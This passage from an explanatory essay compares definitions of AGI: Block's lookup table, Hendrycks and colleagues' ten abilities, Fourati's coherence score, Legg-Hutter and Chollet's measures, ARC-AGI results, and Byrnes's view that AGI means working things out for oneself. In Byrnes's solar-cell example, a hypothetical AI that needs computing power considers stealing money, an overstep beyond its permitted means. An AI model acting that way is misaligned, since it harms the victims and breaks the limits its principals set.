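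Two other replies question the counterexample itself. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), asks where the table's entries come from. Suppose they came from running a computer model of a human mind through every possible conversation and saving the results. Programmers often speed up a program by storing results in advance, and the table would be an extreme case. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the original program with a mind cannot simply dismiss the faster version. This argument makes the table less obviously mindless, but it relies on how the answers were produced, so their origin still matters.

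*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, so nobody has to examine its internal workings. Questions about current events would quickly expose one weakness, since a table completed last year has no entries based on this morning's news. A defender of Block could reply that a castaway who gets no news is still intelligent, and that the machine need only imitate the castaway.

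### Matching a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the conversation with a set of tests. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs. The definition leaves out physical skills and specialist job skills, so its standard is narrower than "most economically valuable work".

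Hendrycks and colleagues took the abilities to test from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and finding groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. They treat each group as evidence of a shared ability, such as working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of the total score. A system has to score 100% to count as an AGI.

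| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
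| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a novel draft seen yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

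GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but scored zero on storing new long-term memories. It also scored zero on avoiding invented facts, which is part of memory retrieval. One question used to test this is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never happened.

These scores are out of date. The project's website still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI has since released several GPT-6 models. The definition specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, but two graders may reach different totals.

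The zero for memory depends partly on what counts as remembering. Developers work around the missing memory by putting a lot of earlier material into the prompt, or by having the model search a database before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". In their view, a very long prompt makes up for missing long-term memory, but it takes a lot of computation and fails on work that lasts days or weeks. Searching a database makes up for unreliable recall, but it hides the model's lack of a lasting, updatable memory of its own experience, because the model can find a document without having learned from it.

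The sample tasks give some support to Brockman's view that where a system keeps its memories is a detail. If a model with a notebook can summarize last week's draft, apply its user's corrections and follow a procedure it learned on Monday, it has done what the memory tests require. Withholding marks because the memories are in a file would be judging the process rather than the result. But if the model can only find sentences in the file, and makes the same mistakes after a month on the job as on the first day, the notebook is hiding a gap in its abilities. Tests that last for weeks would distinguish these two cases much better than a test the next morning.

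Tests designed for people can also miss abilities that machines lack. The statistical method behind the ten abilities finds ways in which people differ, so it would miss an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by testing things that examiners normally take for granted in an educated adult, such as remembering a conversation from the day before. They acknowledge that the list is not exhaustive.

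### How an average can hide a gap

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can make a very uneven system look well rounded. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory storage would score 90%, but it would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten ability scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total. Under a simple average, a high score in one ability makes up for a low score in another. Fourati argues that this is wrong for general intelligence because the abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory. His measure uses a family of averages with a setting, *p*, that controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. With each score *s* written as a number between 0 and 1, the formula is:

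average at *p* = (mean of *s*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. At *p* = 0 the formula is undefined, so it is replaced by the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which the weakest score dominates. Fourati calculates the result for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results, replacing any score of zero with one millionth because the calculation would otherwise fail.

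Two hypothetical systems could both average 54% across the ten abilities, one by scoring 54% on each and the other by scoring 60% on nine and zero on the tenth.

| Measure | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 54% | 54% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 54% | 49% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 54% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 54% | 0.001% |
| Coherence-based score | 54% | 23% |

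Both have the same ordinary average, but the coherence-based score falls by more than half for the uneven one. Real models show the same pattern. Fourati gives GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58%, one point above the total in the table of abilities, and a coherence-based score of 24%. For GPT-4, the scores are 27% and 7%.

But the new score is very sensitive to small changes in an ability score near zero. If the uneven system scored 1% instead of 0% on its worst ability, its ordinary average would barely change, while its coherence-based score would jump from 23% to 36%. Graders who mark in whole percentage points cannot reliably detect such a small difference. The 24% for GPT-5 is best read as a sign that at least one ability is missing, and the list of ten scores shows which.

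Fourati also defends the measure by comparing it with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles on which a version of GPT-5 scored about 18%, closer to 24% than to 58%. Two similar numbers are weak evidence, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on the benchmark, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That score would fit the coherence-based measure only if Astra had also filled nearly every gap in its other abilities, including memory.

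The same systems count as AGI under both measures, because a system reaches 100% on either one only if it has full marks in all ten abilities. The measures differ in how much progress towards AGI they assign to a system that falls short.

### Whether "human level" means anything definite

All of these tests rely on "human level" being a definite standard, which Majumdar (2026) disputes in *The Relativity of AGI*. People differ in education, culture, experience and tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way of combining scores, so "as good as a human" has no fixed reference point. Majumdar adds that choosing a representative person would not help, because people are not general in any formal sense. They are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine.

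Whether a model passes the imitation game can depend on who the players are. GPT-4.5 without its persona was statistically indistinguishable from a person when the players came from Prolific, but not when they were students. The students may have had an advantage because they could ask each other about campus life.

One reply is to state the reference point. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind used percentiles of skilled adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues used their ten abilities. The "well-educated adult" in Hendrycks's definition is somebody who has mastered everything on the tests, which is a higher bar than having a degree. Majumdar's own framework permits claims about generality as long as they specify the tasks, how often each kind comes up, the measure of success and the resources allowed. So the objection defeats the bare phrase "human level", but it is much weaker against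 a claim like "at least as good as the median accountant at these tasks, in the same time".

In another reply, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026), from fields including philosophy, linguistics and data science, argue that we should judge AI as we judge individual people. We accept that a person has general intelligence without specifying a set of tasks, even though nobody can do everything. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they look for increasingly strong evidence instead of one decisive test. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think leading LLMs have reached the first two, and that this is enough because few people reach the third. They conclude that "we have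 artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

This is a reasonable answer to the objection that "human level" is meaningless, since a vague term can still have clear cases. It gives less support to the claim that LLMs are among those cases. A gold medal is good evidence that a teenager has general ability because people who can win one can nearly always do many other things, such as remember what they did yesterday. GPT-5's scores show that this inference can fail for a machine.

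Chen and colleagues could answer that a person with severe amnesia may still be intelligent. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of events, yet he scored above average on intelligence tests. Hendrycks and colleagues could accept this and point out that Molaison needed care for the rest of his life. They want an AGI to have all the abilities of a healthy educated adult. Chen and colleagues want to know whether it has the kind of intelligence that any ordinary person has, and an LLM could meet that standard while falling well short of the one Hendrycks and colleagues set.

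### How the four systems compare with people

The lookup table passes the imitation game, as Block designed it to. It could also do the tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues set, if its entries covered pictures and sounds as well as text. Memory is the doubtful case, because the table never changes. It can still answer a question about last week's conversation by looking up everything said since then as one very long question, which is an extreme version of the long-prompt workaround. If the graders refused to count this lookup as memory, the table would score 90%, or about 38% on Fourati's measure, and would not be an AGI.

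The combiner's hardest task in the imitation game would be hiding what it knows. An interrogator who received expert answers on patent law, cell biology and medieval Latin would soon guess that it was a machine. But the combiner has every known technique, including playing dumb. It would do extremely well on the ten abilities too, since educated adults solve calculus problems and plan trips with methods that other people invented. Never having a new kind of idea would not hurt it on either test, but its total score on the abilities depends on whether it can store new memories, which combining published methods does not guarantee.

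The imitator passes the imitation game almost by definition. It would probably score below 100% on the ten abilities, because it copies the mistakes of the person it imitates, and a typical surveyor has forgotten some calculus and most of the Big Five personality traits. If it imitated someone who had mastered all the tests, it would qualify as an AGI. Chen and colleagues judge AI by the standard they apply to individual people, so they would have little reason to exclude even an imitator of a typical surveyor.

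On its first day, the learner would lose the imitation game within a few messages. It would store new memories and work out unfamiliar rules well but have almost no general knowledge, a gap that Fourati's measure would penalize heavily. A few years of schooling would fix that, just as schooling turns children who would fail the same tests into well-educated adults.

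## Definitions by ability to learn

Some researchers think intelligence is the ability to learn. They see skills as a product of intelligence, so a system could have any number of skills and still not be intelligent.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet imagines an engineer who solves a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes the solution as a program. The program solves that puzzle as well as the engineer does, but only the engineer can solve the next one. Chollet concludes that the intelligence belongs entirely to the engineer, and that the program only records the solution, as paper records a proof.

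Training a program instead of writing it by hand doesn't necessarily change this. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top human players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet argues that developers can always produce skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. *What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) similarly argues that people often stop calling a machine intelligent after it succeeds because they realize that its developers had solved the problem for it.

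Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition is narrower than the everyday meaning, which also covers an experienced doctor's judgement. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, expresses doubt that intelligence is only the efficient acquisition of skills, but treats this ability as one sign of it. Chollet presents his definition as useful for research, not as the one true definition.

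### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter earlier defined intelligence, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing.

One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a few rounds and changes its guess. Nobody explains the game to the agent, so it has to learn from what happens.

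The formula adds up how well the agent does in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum (Σ) covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row are simple, because a short program can print them. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no short description.
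- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits all four numbers and gives 58.

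An agent built for one environment has very low universal intelligence. If describing chess takes 1,000 bits, perfect chess adds only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to Deep Blue's score. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has brought after each observation. It takes the action with the highest reward in the table 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it would get some reward in a huge range of environments where Deep Blue could do nothing, so it scores higher.

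Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

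Another problem is that K measures program length, which depends on the language used, or strictly on the reference machine that runs the program. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable machines changes K by only a small constant. But K is an exponent, so a difference of 30 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent count as optimal. The formula still clearly defines what it would mean to be good at everything, but it is less convincing as a way to rank two real systems.

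### Chollet's measure

Universal intelligence depends only on how an agent behaves. An agent that somehow started out knowing the right action in every situation would score at least as well as one that had to learn. Chollet's measure also takes into account where the skill came from. Roughly, a system's score on one task is

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system has before it starts on the task, and experience is the useful new information it gets while learning. A system that reaches the same skill with less of either is more intelligent.

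A task has high generalization difficulty when the simplest solution to the cases already seen differs greatly from a solution to the cases still to come. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line, each labelled "true" or "false". Suppose a system is told that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would get this right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15.

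The full formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

- The average covers a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value people place on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, the series of situations and feedback from which the system learns, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that get the system to θ, so it loses credit if it succeeds only some of the time.
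- P (priors) is the share of the solution that the system already contains at the start.
- E (experience) is the relevant new information it receives, relative to the length of the solution.
- GD (generalization difficulty) is the share of the solution still missing from the starting system and the simplest program that fits the training cases put together.

"The solution" here is the shortest program that does the task well enough. Suppose it is 1,000 bits long for one kind of puzzle, and three systems all end up solving these puzzles perfectly. To keep the arithmetic simple, let θ, ω and the probability of success all be 1.

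The first system has the solution stored and needs only 10 bits to find it. The second starts with 200 bits of useful basics, such as counting and recognizing shapes, and gets the other 800 from a few worked examples. The simplest program that fits those examples is still missing 500 bits, because it leaves out details that don't matter until later. The third starts with the same basics but has to see everything five times to learn it, and the measure counts each repetition against it.

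| | Stored answer | Quick learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.01 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Generalization difficulty | at most 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | **at most 0.01** | **0.5** | **0.12** |

All three would get the same mark on an ordinary exam. On Chollet's measure, the quick learner scores at least fifty times as high as the system with the stored answer. Stored knowledge lowers a system's score because it both raises the priors and reduces the generalization difficulty.

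An experienced surveyor therefore gets almost no credit for measuring an ordinary field. Chollet would accept this and say that a test of the surveyor's intelligence should use unfamiliar tasks. Knowledge irrelevant to a task hardly lowers the score, so an education in poetry wouldn't count against the surveyor on a new kind of puzzle.

Like universal intelligence, the measure relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. The choice of tasks and their values is also subjective, as Chollet acknowledges. On this view, people are general only "in a limited sense", much as a fit person can run, swim and climb but can't survive on Venus. For AI meant to resemble human intelligence, Chollet proposes using tasks that people can do and comparing the AI's results with theirs.

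### The ARC-AGI tests

Along with the measure, Chollet published a test now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to colour in every area that a blue line encloses. The tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes have an inside and an outside.

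Retrieval should fail because every task has its own rule and too few examples for ordinary training, and the tasks used for official scores are secret. People find the tasks fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the secret ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning, and people take about five minutes per task, compared with thirty seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

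The protection against retrieval has since weakened. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the organization that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, explains how developers can get around this protection. They can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The Foundation believes this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. In testing, it gave Google's Gemini 3 grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for, yet the model's reasoning used the right colours.

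ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or click on a square, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The secret games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

A system's score for a level is the ratio of human actions to system actions, squared. The human count is roughly that of the median tester who finished the level. A system that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking does not count as an action, so the score is a fairly direct measure of how much experience of the game the system needed.

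The table shows how scores have changed. Most figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation, some of them from its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The GPT-5.4 Pro score comes from IntuitionLabs, and the December contest result comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The November scores come from Mowshowitz's article on Astra 6.2 and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

| Test | Date | System | Score |
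|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Contest entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
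| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (99.9% with adapter) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (100% with adapter) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The 2020 winner was a crude program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. The 2024 entry used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on each puzzle's examples before the model answers it. LLMs improved once developers trained them to reason at length. According to the Foundation, models with only pretraining still do badly even on ARC-AGI-1.

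### What the adapter changes

Astra's two scores in September came from the same model in two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each frame of the game and passes on its moves. Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness, an adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores.

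The adapter gives the model no instructions on how to play. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the company already uses both settings in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. In July, the settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. By contrast, the Foundation reports that a harness designed with knowledge of three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another.

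The human testers could remember what they were thinking on the previous move, so the score with the adapter is the fairer comparison with people. The standard score measures how well a model selects what to write down without help. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to cope under the standard conditions, and now publishes both scores.

Astra, with the adapter and at its highest reasoning effort, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Even its score of 62.7% is probably above what an average person would get. ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier.

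ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI. When it released ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra got one. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they leave out much of the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. ARC Prize has not raised its standard, and its position is reasonable because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The 55 secret games test only a small sample of those skills.

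The score also leaves out computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's measure leaves out computation and energy too, though he notes that other versions could include them.

### Adaptation under limited resources

Other researchers think these resource requirements belong in the definition. Pei Wang, who developed a reasoning system called NARS, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources" (quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, 2026). Such a system doesn't know enough to have an answer ready for everything and lacks the resources to try every possibility, so the definition excludes both a giant store of answers and brute-force search.

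Xu proposes a looser version that requires resources to be limited but not insufficient, so training an ordinary neural network counts as intelligent. But Xu adds that a typical trained system shows intelligence only during training, not when people test it. ARC-AGI-3 makes that claim hard to defend for recent LLMs. Astra's weights stay fixed while it plays the benchmark's games, but it starts each one without knowing the rules and works them out from what happens. Xu's definition of adaptation requires better performance and a change in the system's internal state, and Astra's notes and retained reasoning could be that change.

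Bennett also defines intelligence as adaptation, and measures it by how much energy and how many examples a system needs. Astra's win over the human testers looks much less impressive by that standard, because ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

Bennett calls an AGI an "artificial scientist", meaning a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It has to decide what is worth finding out, plan useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of this, because players have to experiment to discover the rules of its games. But the games supply the problem, so they don't test whether a system can choose one, as a scientist must.

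### The case against generality

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argues for keeping adaptation but dropping the word "general". It argues that people only seem general because they can't see their own blind spots, and points out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer.

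Their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They say this is closest to Chollet's definition, except that they don't call it general and don't want to measure it against human performance.

They argue partly from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, suppose a system sees two symbols, each 0 or 1, and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences. Each opening pair is followed by 0 in one of them and by 1 in another, so any rule the system uses will be right in exactly four of the eight. A rule can do better only if some sequences are more common than others.

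The no free lunch theorem averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern and don't need solving. Chollet notes that the tasks that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the theorem in a similar way, by giving simple environments more weight. So the theorem rules out a system that beats every other system at everything, but not one that can learn whatever people can learn, and more.

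Goldfeder and colleagues make a more practical version of the argument. A system has limited time, memory and energy, so one that spreads them over many tasks will usually do worse at a given task than one that concentrates on it. They conclude that people should use different AIs for different tasks, such as folding proteins and folding laundry.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had answered a similar argument from the neuroscientist Blake Richards. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes says that a general system doesn't have to fold proteins itself. It could download AlphaFold, the specialist program for the job, or if AlphaFold didn't exist, read the literature and invent it. Byrnes suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann, given thirty years, a laboratory and all the relevant papers, might well build a protein-folding program, a robot traffic guard or a factory for new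 materials. Those products have little in common, but working out what to build and building it takes much the same abilities each time.

Astra has done this on a small scale. In an experimental harness that let it write and run code, it built separate tools for the games it played. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols, according to ARC Prize.

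Byrnes's reply seems right about what a general system could do, but specialization is still useful because building a tool takes time and the finished tool may be a specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves suggest combining specialists into larger systems. If one system can build and run all the specialists that people need, the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call it general. Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk make the related complaint that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues deny this and say that people have neither.

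### Whether broad pretraining can pass for learning

An LLM is trained on so much text that very few tasks are entirely new to it. In 2019, Chollet described an extreme version of this, a program that stores a huge number of situations, each with the right response, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar one it has stored. With enough examples, it can master any video game. However much data it gets, it generalizes only to situations very similar to those it has seen, but a tester who used only familiar kinds of situation would never notice this limit.

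The ARC Prize Foundation thinks that LLMs have gone beyond this, but not as far as people have. It says reasoning models can automate a field if their training covered it well and answers can be checked exactly, while human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of the field in this way. The Foundation wrote this in the spring of 2026, when no model could reach 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

A few months later, Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. The secret games are unlike earlier video games and mostly unlike the public ones, so it can't have looked up how to play them. Practice on other invented games may have helped, though we can't tell how much from a score alone. But even a practised player has to work out the rules of a new game, and Astra did so from very little experience, which is learning in the ordinary sense.

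It is harder to say how Astra would do on Chollet's full measure, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the experience a model gets inside the game but not what it knew beforehand. Chollet wrote in 2019 that testers should not use a test like this on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, and every LLM has far more than the core knowledge assumed here. Nobody can say how much of the solution to a particular game was already in Astra's weights, so the priors term in his measure can't be calculated.

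A defender of LLMs can reply that people don't start from nothing, since evolution gave them core knowledge and years of ordinary life taught them much more. Chollet allows for innate knowledge but tries to give people and AI systems the same amount. This seems fair for comparing two methods of learning, but an employer who wants to know how quickly a system will learn next month's work doesn't need to know how much training data it had.

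It helps to judge the training process and the finished model separately. Pretraining is very inefficient, since it needs trillions of words where a child needs vastly fewer. The model it produces can learn quickly within a single session, although it may not keep what it has learned. Broad pretraining can imitate learning on a test made of familiar tasks, but it can't do so by itself on unfamiliar ones. A tester can check whether a system is learning by giving it tasks that are less and less like anything in its training data. A system that relies on having seen similar tasks should fail abruptly, while one that learns should need more examples but still succeed.

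### How the four systems fare as learners

Whether the lookup table counts as intelligent depends on which of these definitions is used. Legg and Hutter place no limits on how an agent works inside, so a table with the right action for every situation people could put it in would score very well in those environments. On Chollet's measure it scores almost nothing, because it had all its answers from the start. Chollet agrees with Block that it matters how a system came by its answers. Wang's definition also excludes the table, because it never adapts and needs unlimited storage. The table would still get full marks on ARC-AGI-3, because players interact with the games only through moves and it would have an entry for every position.

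ARC tasks rarely need a new kind of idea. They are difficult because the solver must work out, from a few examples, which familiar ideas to combine and how. A combiner that can do this quickly is acquiring a new skill, which these definitions count as intelligence. One that has to try millions of combinations first does badly, particularly if each attempt uses up a move. The combiner's knowledge of every published method also counts as prior knowledge wherever it is relevant, so the combiner gets the most credit for solving tasks unlike anything in the literature. It can qualify as intelligent without inventing the mathematical concept of a limit, as long as it could learn the concept from a teacher as fast as a person does.

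Whether the imitator qualifies depends on what it copies. A typical surveyor given an unfamiliar instrument makes mistakes for a few days and then gets used to it. An imitator that also copies this learning process learns at a human pace, and if it can do the same in every other job, it meets the ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI. One that copies only established practice fails as soon as the practice changes. Neither version could be a superhuman adaptable intelligence, because an imitator never exceeds the people it imitates.

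The learner scores highest of the four on Chollet's measure because it starts with almost no priors and needs only a few examples. If it learns as efficiently as people do, and can learn anything they can, it is an AGI by the Foundation's definition on its first day, even though it can't yet measure a field.

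## Definitions by ability to produce new ideas

Some researchers think an AGI should be able to come up with new concepts without being taught them. A student can learn the mathematical concept of a limit from a teacher in an afternoon, but somebody had to come up with it first. These researchers don't count a system as an AGI if it only retrieves and recombines what people already know, no matter how many jobs it can do or how fast it learns what people show it.

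The best argument for these definitions comes from human history. People began with no books and nobody to copy, and went on to invent farming, writing, science and computers. If AGI means a machine with the ability that made people powerful, then a machine that only reuses what people have already invented isn't AGI.

### Knowing how and working out how

Steven Byrnes, who argued that a general system could invent AlphaFold if it didn't already exist, contrasts two pictures of AI. In the first, AI is a better version of today's products and knows how to do many things. In the second, AI often doesn't know how to do what people ask, so it works out a way and invents tools as it goes. Byrnes uses "AGI" only for the second kind, and says in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a short 2024 FAQ, that ChatGPT definitely doesn't qualify. An AGI in this sense could found and run a company as well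 as the best human chief executive, or invent new science and technology from scratch.

In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes gives the example of an AI trying to invent a better solar cell. It notices that its simulations are slow, looks into renting more computing power, realizes that it needs money, and considers stealing some. Nobody told it that designing solar cells involves raising funds. If it needed advertising copy and couldn't write any, it could train another AI to write it, and Byrnes would count the two together as an AGI.

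Liron Shapira's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from February 2026, includes a thought experiment that makes the standard more precise. Millions of LLMs spend thousands of years in a sealed box, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Millions of people in a similar position, with nobody to give them knowledge, produced language, science and a global economy. Byrnes doubts that the LLMs would keep inventing knowledge and building on it, partly because he thinks they get most of their ability from imitation. He accepts that an LLM might reach a new mathematical concept if existing work was already on the verge of it, but doubts that it could then explore the concept for months and build a field on it.

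Nobody can run this experiment, and Byrnes himself calls it an "insane example", but it shows that he cares less about a single new idea than about ideas that lead to more ideas.

One commenter on the FAQ objected that the two pictures differ only in degree, because LLMs will look like a new intelligent species once developers give them longer prompts, more senses, a robot body and better reasoning. Byrnes accepts that the line is not sharp but thinks some systems would clearly be past it. Such clear cases are enough to make the distinction meaningful, but the lack of a sharp line makes real models hard to classify. For example, GPT-6 Astra built tools for unfamiliar games, which fits the picture of working things out, but only on a small scale.

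### Ideas people reach for themselves

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" if people reach it through their own thinking instead of copying it. An originary idea doesn't have to be new to the world. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus originarily, even though one of them was first. Researchers can therefore test for this ability with old ideas that the system hasn't seen, which is why some train models only on text from before a historical cut-off date.

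Benson-Tilsen argues that children learn mostly in this way. They work out for themselves that some things are for sitting on, and later attach the word "chair" to that concept, rather than copying the concept from adults. Children's mistakes support this. A toddler who calls a cow "doggie" can't have copied that category from adults, because no adult uses the word that way.

Benson-Tilsen thinks LLMs and image generators don't get their concepts this way. The essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, in which Benson-Tilsen also says AGI is probably decades away, describes an LLM's concepts as fixed and partial. The model can combine them in new ways and draw conclusions from them, but it can't rework them to fit a new situation. A child who thinks of numbers as ways of counting apples, for example, has to change that concept to make sense of −3. Benson-Tilsen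 thinks people make such changes quickly and often, and that LLMs wouldn't make them even with more training of the current kind.

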